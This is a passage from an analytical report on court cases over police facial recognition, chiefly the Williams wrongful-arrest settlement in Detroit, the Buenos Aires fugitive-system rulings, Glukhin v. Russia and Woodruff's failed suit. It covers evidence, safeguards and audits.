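The judgment had its widest effect through national guidance. The Court of Appeal had suggested that the government could amend the Surveillance Camera Code to deal with watchlists and locations, so that forces would at least be consistent. The Home Office revised the code in 2021, telling chief officers to publish the categories of people they may put on a watchlist and their criteria for when and where to deploy. The College of Policing issued national guidance on live facial recognition the following year, and London's Metropolitan Police later wrote its own policy on the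 same two questions. Chief officers must have regard to the code. Failing to follow it does not by itself make them liable in court, but a judge hearing a claim may take the failure into account.

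## Detroit, 2020 to 2024: the Williams arrest and the settlement

Robert Williams, a Black father of two who lives near Detroit, spent about 30 hours in jail in January 2020 for a theft he had no part in. The ACLU, which represented him, says his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false facial recognition match.

Williams's lawyers described the police investigation in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), after two years of collecting police records and questioning officers under oath. The complaint is one side's account, and no judge or jury ruled on it. But the police chief and other city officials had already conceded its main points in July 2020, at a public meeting of the Board of Police Commissioners, which approves Detroit's police policies.

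### From a blurry still to a warrant

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from the watchmaker Shinola's shop in Detroit. He stayed for two minutes, mostly with his back to the security cameras, and wore a baseball cap that hid part of his face. The lighting was poor and the cameras filmed him from above. A salesperson had talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds, so the police had a far better source than the video.

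Detroit police took over the case within days and then did nothing for five months. On 8 March 2019 a detective sent a still from the video to the department's intelligence analysts, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. Three days later the state police returned a report naming Williams. The software had matched the still to the photograph on his expired driving licence. The search did not return his current licence photograph as a likely match, although it was also on file. This was a reason to doubt the match, because both photographs would have shown the thief if Williams had been guilty.

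The report to Detroit gave only Williams's name, without his similarity score or the other candidates the search had returned, and nobody in Detroit asked for them. It carried a warning in capital letters that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest.

Donald Bussa, the detective whom Williams later sued, took over the case in May. He put Williams's current licence photograph into a line-up of six. Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, and the employee Bussa approached never took part, so Bussa showed the photographs to a security consultant under contract to Shinola. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only in the same video that the police had. Another detective had told her that facial recognition had produced a match. While Bussa stood a few feet away, she compared the six photographs with a still she had brought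 and chose Williams.

This line-up was worse than the kind the ACLU criticised in its later brief, in which an eyewitness picks out a lookalike, because the consultant, unlike an eyewitness, had no memory of the culprit. She was repeating the software's comparison using the same poor video, and she already knew the software had found a match.

Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. He reported that facial recognition had produced a "hit" and that the consultant had picked Williams out of a line-up. He left out, among other things, that:

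- the consultant had not seen the theft, and knew about the match before she made her choice
- the still was dark and blurry, with the man's face turned away and partly covered
- the match was to an expired licence photograph, although the state had a newer one
- the police had a number plate from other thefts that Bussa thought the same man had committed, and nothing connected it to Williams

A sergeant in the timekeeping section, who had no experience of investigations, approved the request because no supervisor from Bussa's chain of command was in the office. The county prosecutor's office then authorised it, and a magistrate issued the warrant in late August. Bussa did not send the video to the prosecutor's office or the magistrate, and the three reviewers could hardly have spotted the problem from what he had written.

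Police arrested Williams in his driveway on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. The next day two investigators showed him the still. He held it up beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in the picture. They told him they had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours. Two weeks after the arrest, prosecutors dropped the charge but reserved the right to bring it again.

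### What discovery brought out

Detroit bought facial recognition software in 2017 for $1 million, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The city had no written policy on using it until April 2019. When the first detective sent off the still in March 2019, no rule specified how clear a picture had to be, which crimes justified a search or who should check the result.

Under public pressure, the department issued two sets of rules in April. One was a training directive, mostly about cameras on traffic lights, with two sentences on facial recognition. The other, a more substantial procedure for the intelligence unit, directed analysts to assess the quality of each probe image and have a second examiner check any lead. But detectives did not have to know or follow the procedure, and its checks did not apply to searches by the state police.

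On 19 September 2019 the police adopted a stricter policy, Manual Directive 307.5, which limited facial recognition searches to violent crimes and home invasions and required two levels of review before an analyst could send a lead to a detective. The new rules would have prohibited a search over stolen watches. Williams's warrant was then less than a month old, but the directive did not require anyone to recheck warrants based on earlier searches, and officers arrested him almost four months later.

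The police have not always been clear about this sequence. James Craig, then the police chief, told the Board in July 2020 that the wrongful arrest would not have happened if the September directive had come earlier. The department later said it had created a specific policy "following the incident", in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*. The directive came after the search and the line-up but before the arrest, so the department could still have stopped the arrest by reviewing its open warrants.

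Discovery also showed that Bussa had received little training. According to Williams's lawyers, the department taught him nothing about facial recognition, line-ups or warrant requests when it made him a detective. They alleged that it had run no formal school for new detectives from at least 2017 to 2020. Officers ticked a box on a computer to confirm that they had read a new policy. Colleagues generally let the officer in charge run a case his own way, and they did not correct Bussa even when they saw him show a line-up to someone who was not a witness.

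These details mattered because Williams was suing the city as well as the detective. Leaving detectives to teach themselves is better evidence of a faulty policy or custom than one careless warrant request. Craig had told the Board that Bussa's investigation was "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work", which was true but put most of the blame on one man. A laboratory test of the software would have found none of these problems, since they all arose in the decision to run the search or after it.

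Williams's lawyers had difficulty getting evidence from the city. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that in June 2023, a year after winning an order for documents and answers, they asked the court twice to penalise the city. In one motion, they alleged that the city had failed to send a properly prepared witness to testify on its behalf. The city also agreed to give another plaintiff, Michael Oliver, the documents it was producing for Williams. The case never went to trial, but the ACLU has since published many of the depositions and expert reports, so anyone planning a similar suit can use them.

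### The chief's 96%

In June 2020 Craig said that if officers relied on the software alone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify." *Vice* put the figure in its headline but left out his condition. Oliver's lawyers, Robinson and Kuhn, went further in their *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021) and gave the remark as the reason for their client's false arrest.

Craig was describing what would happen if officers took the software's answer as final, with no analyst to reject bad matches and no detective to look for other evidence. He was apparently guessing, and he cited no test or count of cases. The department would have struggled to produce such a count, because it told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had no data on how often searches had led to an arrest or conviction. The closest available figure is from 2020, when 60% of the department's 115 search requests, or about 69, produced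 a possible match. Nobody has published how many of those matches identified the right person.

Even an accurate count of this kind would not give the algorithm's error rate, which testers measure using searches whose answers they already know. Craig's 96% seems to cover every search that fails to identify the culprit, even if the culprit has no photograph in the database or the picture is too poor for anybody to recognise. The length of the candidate list also matters. If a search returns 25 people including the culprit, the search has succeeded, but 24 of the 25, or 96%, are the wrong person. This is only an illustration, since Craig did not say how long the lists were.

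In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the British police database software almost always ranked the right person first when that person was in the database. The result does not disprove Craig's estimate, because the software was a different product and used much clearer photographs, but it shows how much the two kinds of figure can differ.

Williams's lawyers used the remark as evidence that the city knew facial recognition was unreliable and had still failed to train its officers. The remark is weak evidence of this because Craig made it five months after the arrest. The warning printed on the state police's report is much stronger evidence because the department received it in March 2019, before the line-up and the warrant request.

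### The settlement

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ended the case on 28 June 2024 with its *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice*. The order dismissed Williams's claims, attached his agreement with the city and kept the court's power to enforce that agreement for four years. The city council had approved a $300,000 payment, the political news service MIRS reported in *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*.

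The agreement states that the city does not admit liability, although in July 2020 the city's top lawyer had told the Board that the case was indefensible and that "we would be conceding liability".

Under the agreement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone or request a warrant based only on a facial recognition search result, or on a search result plus a line-up identification. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records, and written approval from two commanding officers. The directive does not specify how strong the additional evidence must be, so much still depends on those officers' judgment.

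Before the police hold a photo line-up, a supervisor must also check that reliable evidence other than the search result connects the suspect to the crime. This is probably the most valuable rule in the agreement, because it stops the police from using a line-up to turn a lookalike into a suspect. The settlement also includes the department's previously announced ban on putting the photograph found by the software into a line-up. That ban would not have helped Williams, because Bussa used a newer photograph of him.

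Other rules address how Bussa ran his line-up. Only a witness who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up. The officer showing the photographs must not know which person is the suspect and must show them one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that facial recognition was involved. The witness must record how confident they are, and the police must film the procedure unless that is impossible.

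The disclosure rules are unusually detailed. The analyst's report must accompany any warrant request for the person it names. Together, the report and the form analysts use to vet a search must include the original probe image, any edited versions, and a note of anything in the picture that might make the result less reliable, such as low light, low resolution or the angle of the face. The analyst must also state when the police or the state took the matching photograph, how many other photographs of that person are in the database, and when those were taken. With this information, the magistrate in Williams's case could have seen that the software had not returned his newer licence photograph. The report must also include a warning that any result is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database.

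If prosecutors charge anyone in a case where the police used facial recognition, the police must give the prosecutors these documents. The text of the settlement does not require police or prosecutors to tell defence lawyers about the search, although Michigan Public reported that it did. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* says only that the information may then become available to the defence.

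The agreement also gave the department a year to train detectives in precinct units that use facial recognition. The training had to cover how a search works, what makes a picture unreliable, and studies that found the technology less accurate on people with darker skin. New detectives, sergeants and lieutenants must also receive training on the new rules, and all officers must go over them every year.

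For four years, the city may not weaken the protections it added after Williams sued, and it must show the ACLU any proposed change. Either side can ask the judge to enforce the agreement during that time. Anyone else the police wrongly arrest in those years is not a party to the agreement, so they would have to rely on Williams's lawyers to enforce it or bring a new suit.

### Which rules came from the lawsuit

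The settlement packages older rules with new ones, so it would be wrong to credit Williams's lawsuit with all of them.

| Rule | When the police adopted or announced it |
|---|---|
| A search result is a lead and not an identification | April 2019, for the intelligence unit |
| Searches only for violent crimes and home invasions, with two levels of review | September 2019 |
| Two captains review warrant requests; an officer who does not know the suspect shows line-up photographs one at a time | August 2023 |
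| Independent evidence before a line-up; no arrest on a search result plus a line-up | 2024 settlement |
| Details of image quality and edits for magistrates and prosecutors | 2024 settlement |
| Facial recognition training for detectives, audit of old cases, four-year ban on weakening the rules | 2024 settlement |

The August 2023 changes came days after Porcha Woodruff sued over her own mistaken arrest. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that James White, who had succeeded Craig as chief, announced that officers could not use images from facial recognition in a photo line-up. According to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*, he also said the practice already violated department policy. White spoke of requiring other evidence as well, so the settlement may have made binding what he had already promised.

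The table probably understates what litigation achieved. By August 2023 the city faced three suits over false matches, and it began settlement talks with Williams the following month, according to the ACLU of Michigan. The lawsuits also produced much of the bad publicity that might, on its own, have led the police to change their rules. Some of the new safeguards, however, extended existing good practice. Three months before the settlement, a presentation by the Detroit Police Department (2024) described analyst training and a process in which a second analyst and then a supervisor checked each lead.

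### An audit with no published findings

The agreement also required the department's Civil Rights Division to review, within 180 days, every case in which a facial recognition lead had preceded an arrest or a warrant. The review covered the period from 22 February 2017, when the department's log of searches began, to 10 August 2023. For each case, the auditors had to establish whether the police had held a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If the auditors found an arrest or warrant based only on a search result, or only on a search result and a line-up, the department had to tell the prosecutor.

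Such cases could involve people still living with a conviction. In Insurance Journal (2024), Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said that people arrested this way often face heavy pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record. Williams had no record and could prove where he had been.

The audit was due in late December 2024. In spring 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that it was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. The public still did not know how many other arrests had rested on the same kind of evidence.

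The agreement allowed this because it let the department audit itself and did not require it to publish the results, send them to the ACLU or contact the people it had arrested. Those people depend on a prosecutor to act on the department's notice. The lawyers had negotiated precise rules for future line-ups, so it is odd that they accepted such loose ones for the audit, although the city may not have agreed to publication.

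### Fewer searches

Detroit police now rarely use facial recognition. BridgeDetroit reported 28 uses in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 uses in 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) shows that one of the nine searches up to 28 December produced a lead. All nine probe images showed Black men or boys. The department recorded no violations of its policy during the year, though it was assessing its own conduct.

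The department attributes the fall to the rules it introduced under the settlement in August 2024. Those rules probably explain much of it, since an officer has less reason to request a search if the result cannot lead to a line-up without other evidence. But the police had already tightened their rules in August 2023, and they say they have spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022, so other causes may have contributed.

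The fall in searches reduces the risk to innocent people, whatever the software's accuracy. Police may also miss some violent offenders they would otherwise have found. The department has no figures on how many arrests or convictions its earlier searches produced, so its weekly reports cannot show whether the new rules are too strict.

### Oliver, Parks and Reid

Michael Oliver's arrest closely resembled Williams's and involved the same detective, Bussa. A man had snatched a phone, and Bussa used a still from the victim's video in a search that returned Oliver. An officer who knew that Oliver was the suspect then ran the line-up. The warrant request did not mention that Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, while the man in the video had none. Police arrested Oliver on his way to work on 31 July 2019, the day Bussa sent prosecutors his warrant request for Williams. Prosecutors later dropped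 the case against Oliver. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, the city argued that the identification had given Bussa probable cause, that a state court had already ruled against Oliver on that point, and that Bussa had qualified immunity. The city withdrew its request for judgment in March 2024, before the judge ruled on it. It paid Oliver $110,000, and the case closed that August.

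Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 after a false facial recognition match linked him to a theft at a hotel in Woodbridge. According to the ACLU's brief, his suit, *Parks v. McCormac*, settled after discovery, so it produced no judgment on how far police may rely on a match. New Jersey now requires the authorities to notify defendants when they use facial recognition in an investigation, according to BridgeDetroit. Such a rule covers every department in the state, unlike a settlement with one town.

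Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid, who lived there, in November 2022 over handbag thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent nearly a week in jail. He sued the Louisiana detective in federal court in Georgia, and as of December 2024 the case, *Reid v. Bartholomew*, had not reached discovery. The Georgia officers were acting on a Louisiana warrant and had no part in the facial recognition search behind it, so his arrest shows that a mistake by police in one state can lead police in another to arrest the wrong person.

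### A settlement or a judgment

Williams's settlement suggests that negotiation can produce better rules than a judge. In their complaint, his lawyers asked for eight rules for photo line-ups, and the settlement included all eight in substance. It also included the training and most of the disclosure rules they had asked for, as well as an audit they had not requested. A judge who found for Williams could have awarded him damages without changing any police procedure.

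Even if Williams had won the case, he might not have had a right to an order about future searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a man police had put in a chokehold could not obtain an order against future chokeholds unless he was likely to suffer one again. Williams's lawyers pointed out that his photographs were still in the database and that he feared another false match. It is unclear whether this would have been enough, since the risk to any one person is small.

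The city refused some of Williams's larger demands. The settlement contains no declaration that the police violated his rights, no ban on software whose error rates differ by race, and no promise to keep his photographs out of searches. Magistrates do not receive the algorithm's error rates by race and sex, and the directive does not require analysts to disclose the similarity score. According to Michigan Public, Williams had most wanted the police to stop using facial recognition.

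The main argument against settlements is that they do little for people outside the case. Bridges obtained only a declaration, but the Court of Appeal's reasoning applied to other forces and informed national guidance. Williams obtained far more precise rules, but only for one city, and in December 2024 the ACLU knew of no other department that had matched them. His settlement also set no precedent, so officers elsewhere can still claim qualified immunity.

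On balance, Williams was right to settle. A trial could have given him a ruling that helped other people, but he might have lost, or won on the narrow ground that Bussa had misled the magistrate, which would have had little bearing on facial recognition. But every plaintiff with a strong case faces a similar choice, and cities have good reason to pay the strongest ones before a judge can rule. If they all settle, courts will hear only the weaker cases, or none.

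The guarantee in Detroit also ends on 28 June 2028. From then on, the police can ask the Board to relax the directive, and Williams's lawyers can no longer take the city back to the judge. Other police departments in Michigan never had to follow the directive, and they can still send pictures to the state police for a search.

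## Buenos Aires and Strasbourg, 2019 to 2023: proving how a system was used

The police in Cardiff and Detroit admitted using facial recognition, so their opponents could argue from the start about whether it had been used properly. In two other cases, the claimants first had to establish what the authorities had done. In Buenos Aires, a judge sent inspectors into the city's system, and they found thousands of people on the watchlist who should not have been there. In a case from Moscow, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg had nothing to inspect, so it inferred from the circumstances that police had used the technology.

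### Wrong names on the right faces

The Buenos Aires city government launched its Fugitive Facial Recognition System in April 2019. It used live facial recognition, as in Cardiff, but ran on the city's existing security cameras. The watchlist came from CONARC, a national database of people wanted by the courts. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) describes an automatic process that nobody monitored. The system took identity-card numbers from CONARC, used them to fetch each person's biometric data from the national registry of persons, and loaded the results into the search engine behind the cameras.

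One wrong number was therefore enough for the system to flag an innocent person. Guillermo Ibarrola had the same name as a suspect, and somebody had entered his identity number instead of the suspect's. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* reports that police held him for six days before taking him to the city where the crime had happened, and that nobody discovered the error until he was there. The software had apparently worked as intended, since the man in front of the camera was the man in the photograph. A laboratory test would have counted the alert as correct, and a higher match threshold would not have prevented it.

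The claimants told the court that 141 of the 1,648 people police detained after an alert, about one in twelve, were not wanted for anything, according to Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023). The lawyers called all 141 "false positives", a term that does not distinguish a mistaken match from a mistaken record. Biometric Update attributes about 140 police checks or arrests to errors in the database.

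The official in charge of the database told the court that it might lead police to the wrong person because suspects gave false names, court staff made mistakes, and news that a judge had lifted an order could arrive late. His office had no agreement with the city about using the list this way. An update in 2020 cut the list from 46,000 records to 33,000, which suggests that many entries had been out of date. The city did not run the database, but the judges did not accept that as an excuse. In their view, the cameras and the list formed one system, and the city had chosen to connect them.

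### A claim without a victim

The Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA), a non-profit association of lawyers and computing specialists, sued the city in 2020 using an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. ODIA complained that the city had bought the system directly from a private company without public debate, had never assessed its effect on privacy, and was probably using software that made more errors on women and racial minorities.

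The first judge dismissed the claim at once, because ODIA had not shown that the system had harmed anyone in particular and seemed to want a ruling on the law in the abstract. An appeal court revived it in August 2021. The city's constitution lets any inhabitant, or an organisation that defends collective rights, sue over discrimination or a threat to those rights. Under the English rules, ODIA could not have relied on human rights without finding a "victim". Two individuals and the Centre for Legal and Social Studies (CELS), a human rights organisation, later joined the claim.

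By then the city was no longer using the cameras to look for fugitives. It had switched the system off in March 2020 because of the pandemic, when far fewer people were on the streets.

### Ten million requests

The case passed to Judge Roberto Gallardo, who asked the national registry how often the city had requested biometric data. The registry's reply showed about 9.9 million requests between April 2019 and March 2022, while the fugitive list held 35,000 to 40,000 people, according to the national public defender's digest of the rulings, *Nuevas tecnologías y derecho* (MPD Argentina, 2023). CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality of the use of the Fugitive Facial Recognition System* (2023) reports that the requests concerned about 7.5 million people. That is nearly 190 people for every fugitive and more than twice the city's population.

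These numbers did not prove that the cameras had searched for 7.5 million people. The city's agreement with the registry also allowed requests for ordinary criminal investigations, so the police might have been checking identities for those. Gallardo thought the total was far too high to be explained that way. He also pointed out that many of the people had no known connection with the criminal courts but were in the same lists as the fugitives. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* says they included journalists, politicians and human rights activists.

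The city made more than half a million of its requests to the registry in the eleven weeks after 21 December 2021, when the system had already been off for 21 months. Those requests are very unlikely to have been for catching fugitives on camera. They suggest a wider misuse of the registry, or at least a use the city never satisfactorily explained, but they are weak evidence about facial recognition.

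On 11 April 2022 Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the system. He also ordered the Airport Security Police, a national force outside the city's control, to examine its computers.

### What the inspectors found

The inspectors confirmed in an early July report that the city had loaded people whom no court was looking for into the system's search engine. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) puts the number at 15,459. City law allowed the system to search only for people on the fugitive list or named in a court order, so this was a clear breach.

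| | Number | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People on the fugitive list | 35,000 to 40,000 | National justice ministry |
| Requests for biometric data | about 9.9 million | The registry's reply to the judge |
| People those requests concerned | about 7.5 million | CELS, a claimant |
| People in the search engine but not on the list | 15,459 | The inspection |
| Records erased by hand | 356 | The inspection |

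The 15,459 is a more important finding than the more eye-catching 7.5 million, because it establishes that the city put these people on the watchlist. It is about 0.2% of the larger number, but more than a third of the length of the fugitive list.

The inspectors also found 84 people whom the city had apparently entered at the request of Interpol, the international police organisation, without the court order that the law required. For other searches, they could not tell which court had made the request.

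The 356 erased records are perhaps the most troubling. Systems like this routinely mark old records as deleted while keeping a trace of them, as the inspectors expected. Instead, somebody had manually and permanently removed these 356, so nobody can now find out why the system had searched for those people.

El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei* reported that the deputy head of the city government, Emmanuel Ferrario, called Gallardo's suspension order a shoddy operation by the city's political opponents and said the system had caught more than 2,000 murderers and rapists. That figure is hard to believe because it exceeds the claimants' count of everyone the police had detained, and the fugitive list also includes people who have merely failed to answer a summons.

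In July 2022 the city's highest court removed Judge Gallardo from the case by a majority and upheld the city's challenge to his suspension order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). But the inspectors had already finished their work, and the next judge, Elena Liberatori, relied on it.

### The conditions for switching it back on

Liberatori ruled on 7 September 2022 that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally. None of the supervision the law provided for had worked. The city legislature had never set up its monitoring committee, the ombudsman had been unable to audit the system, and the ministry in charge had not checked itself. The city pointed to an audit agreement with the University of La Plata, but had signed it two years after the launch, when the cameras were already off.

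She objected to the system's premature launch in poor conditions, not to facial recognition itself, and she let the city restart it once the supervisory bodies were working. She also said the city would need to register its video surveillance data, study the effect on people's personal data and hold a public debate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* notes that the court treated privacy as a collective right, so an association could defend it for everyone.

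Both sides appealed, and on 28 April 2023 the appeal court largely upheld the ruling. The claimants wanted a permanent ban, arguing that no amount of supervision could make such a system safe. The judges thought it was too early to say, because nobody had yet tried the supervision that the law required. They also refused to abolish the tool because officials might have misused it, and left the question of misuse to a separate criminal complaint. Their reasoning is legally reasonable but a little generous to the city, which benefited from having ignored its own safeguards.

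CELS did win a further condition. The city had never disclosed some technical details of the software, so the court could not tell whether it made more mistakes on some groups than on others. *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* (Costa, 2023) discusses how trade secrecy obstructs testimony on this kind of question. The judges ordered that the software be tested for differences by sex, race and colour before the cameras go back on, and that the city explain the system to residents who ask. This went further than the declaration in the Cardiff case, because the city could not lawfully restart without the test.

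### Waiting for an audit

The system then stayed off for years while the parties argued over how to audit it. Biometric Update reported that in February 2024 the court kept the suspension in place until they agreed on a plan and a budget. Danaide, which had installed the system, later said it could not provide information about the software because it only held a licence for somebody else's product.

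In August 2026, Amnesty International still described the system as suspended. By October a court had lifted the suspension on condition that auditors can examine the system, according to Abel, but the parties had not agreed on what kind of audit to hold. The cameras therefore still appear to be off.

The simplest audit, a test on known faces, would answer the question about bias. It would not have revealed the 15,459 people, because software can correctly recognise someone who should not be on the list. To find them, auditors need the records of who added each person and on whose authority. A third option is to test each component of the system separately, which requires the supplier's cooperation.

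The city now wants a different supplier and a procedure in which judges themselves request each upload. That would deal with the worst problems the inspectors found. But the new supplier may be Clearview AI, an American company from which the city bought a service in November 2025. Clearview's software searches more than 70 billion images collected from the internet, and several European regulators have fined the company for collecting them unlawfully.

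The ruling is also limited to the city of Buenos Aires. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reported that several provinces were adopting similar systems. Javier Milei shared extracts from Gallardo's order in 2022, when he was a member of Congress. He became president the following year, and his security ministry bought Clearview's software in 2025.

### A cardboard figure in the Moscow underground

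Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist whose prosecution had caused a public outcry. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel. They arrested him several days later, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

Glukhin said the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the Telegram pictures, which would be a retrospective search, and then to find and arrest him using live cameras in the underground. The European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* recounts that Moscow had connected more than 3,000 street cameras to a live system in 2017 and added cameras in the underground in 2018. But Russian law did not require police to record such searches, and Glukhin had no document showing that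 they had searched for him.

The Strasbourg judges accepted his account anyway. *European Court of Human Rights: Groundbreaking ruling on facial recognition* gives their three reasons: nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly, the Russian government did not deny using the technology, and there were many reports of police identifying other protesters in this way.

None of these would be enough alone. An acquaintance or an informer could have recognised him from the pictures, and reports about other protesters prove only that the police had the technology and tended to use it. The government's silence probably mattered most. The judges would have had a much harder case if the government had kept no records but flatly denied the search. They were still right to infer that the police had run one, because if a missing record counted against the claimant, the police could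 defeat any complaint by not keeping one.

In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the judges found unanimously that Russia had breached two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights: Article 8, which protects private life, and Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. Because he had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, they held that using such intrusive technology did not meet a "pressing social need". They also worried that it would discourage others from protesting, an effect the judges in the Cardiff case did not consider. They said that live facial recognition requires even stronger safeguards.

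The court left room for police to use facial recognition in other circumstances. Cocito (2024) criticised the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* for treating the technology as highly intrusive but still compatible with fundamental rights. The case concerned a protester fined for a paperwork offence, which is about as easy as such cases get, and it gives little guidance on searches for violent suspects.

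Glukhin could do very little with his victory. Russia had stopped being bound by the Convention on 16 September 2022, as reported in Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use*. That was almost ten months before the ruling. The court could still judge earlier events, but it has no officers to enforce its decisions and relies on other member governments to press a state to comply. Those governments lost their leverage over Russia when it left. The reasoning matters more in countries that remain in the Convention, including Britain, whose courts must take it into account.

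### Inspection and inference

The inspection in Buenos Aires uncovered something that ODIA, whose claim was about bias, privacy and wrongful detentions, had not alleged. The 15,459 people had no way of knowing that the system was being used to search for them, and most of them presumably never noticed anything. A court that waited for one of them to complain would probably never have found out.

A court needs a visible event from which to infer how a system was used. Glukhin knew that the police had found him, and could ask how. If they had searched for him and decided he was of no interest, he would have had nothing to show the judges. A claimant in England, who mostly depends on the police to volunteer the facts, would face the same problem.

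An inspection still depends on the records that survive. The judges in Buenos Aires knew less about the 356 people whose entries somebody erased than the Strasbourg judges knew about Glukhin. Liberatori thought a system of this kind should not let anyone permanently delete records by hand. Such a rule would take little effort to implement and would make any later inspection far more useful.

The software is harder to inspect. In *State v. Arteaga*, a robbery case, a New Jersey appeal court in June 2023 ordered prosecutors to give the defence everything it had requested about a facial recognition search, including the source code, error rates and scores, according to MPD Argentina. The judges reasoned that Francisco Arteaga could not otherwise challenge the witnesses who had identified him after the search. Prosecutors who want a conviction have a strong reason to obey such an order. Buenos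 Aires has a similar reason to find a supplier that will cooperate, because it cannot use the cameras to look for people without an audit.

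## United States, 2025 and 2026: why one wrongful-arrest suit failed and another went ahead

The three earlier American suits over false matches to complete discovery all settled, so no judge had decided whether police may arrest someone because software picked out their photograph and a witness then did the same. The ACLU expected Porcha Woodruff's suit against a Detroit officer to bring the first ruling on a full record of evidence. Woodruff lost on 5 August 2025, and the judge did not decide whether such arrests are lawful because her side had declined to raise the question.

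On 6 November 2026 a judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue suing a detective who, he says, had no evidence against him except a facial recognition match. The judge who ruled against Woodruff applied the same federal law. The results differed mainly because a witness had identified Woodruff.

### Seventy-three candidates

On 29 January 2023 a man in Detroit reported that someone had taken his car at gunpoint. He had spent part of the day with a woman he did not know, and the robber had got out of the vehicle she left in. The next day a woman handed in his stolen phone at a petrol station. The officer in charge, LaShauntia Oliver (not Michael Oliver, who sued over his own arrest), thought the woman on the station's video fitted the description the victim had given. She sent stills to the department's analysts for a facial recognition search.

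Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described what followed in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed that choice and a manager confirmed it. These steps followed the department's 2019 rules. But nobody submitted evidence of how the investigator had narrowed 73 candidates to one. The officer's side said that the investigator and the analyst had FBI training in comparing faces, but provided no documents to prove it and no account of their method.

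In the poor-quality still, the woman was looking to one side and her hat hid her eyebrows, forehead and hairline. The database held arrest photographs, more than five million several years ago according to the ACLU, and nobody knew whether the culprit had ever been arrested in Michigan. The ACLU also cited research in which people choosing a face from such a list of candidates were wrong about half the time.

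A second detective then put Woodruff's photograph in a line-up of six. The software had found a picture of her from 2019, but the detective used one from 2015. The victim chose it, saying he had seen the woman in person for several hours. Officer Oliver asked for a warrant the next day, and a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.

The police had a more promising lead by then. On the day of the search, officers had arrested a man driving the stolen car. When shown a picture of the woman, he called her Trinidad, the name the victim also gave, and said they were Facebook friends. Levy's account of the investigation mentions no attempt to find her that way.

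Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February. She was eight months pregnant, and Officer Oliver saw at once that she could not be the woman in the video. Oliver told a superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate, but each of them left the warrant in force. Woodruff left custody at seven that evening and went to hospital with contractions, and the charges stayed in place for another 19 days.

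Two days after the arrest, the officer applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records. She declared probable cause to believe the records would help the prosecution, but did not mention Woodruff's pregnancy or her tattoo, which the culprit did not have. A judge signed the warrant. The officer said that she wanted to clear Woodruff "even more" and that police never used the warrant. The warrant had no bearing on whether the arrest was lawful, but it suggests that a judge's signature proves little about a suspect when police leave out the main fact.

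### Why the officer won

Both sides asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. The officer was the only remaining defendant. The city had left the case by agreement in November 2024, which ended the claim about its policies or training.

A warrant from a magistrate normally defeats a claim of false arrest. Woodruff could overcome the warrant by showing that the officer's written request did not establish probable cause even if every word was true, or that the officer had knowingly or recklessly misstated or omitted something that mattered to the decision. To test whether it mattered, a judge removes the false statements, adds the missing facts and asks whether the corrected request would still justify an arrest.

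Woodruff's lawyers first argued that a little more work would have cleared her, since a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have shown the officer that she was heavily pregnant. That is true, but Levy held that a challenge to the request itself is limited to "the four corners of the affidavit", meaning what the officer had written down. The lawyers had found no applicable law requiring an officer to keep investigating when she knew of nothing that pointed to innocence. The sentence they quoted from a regional appeal court decision was the court's description of a party's argument.

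They also named three facts missing from the request. One was that the line-up photograph was eight years old. But another detective had chosen it, and they had no evidence that Officer Oliver knew its age. Another was the pregnancy, which Oliver did not know about.

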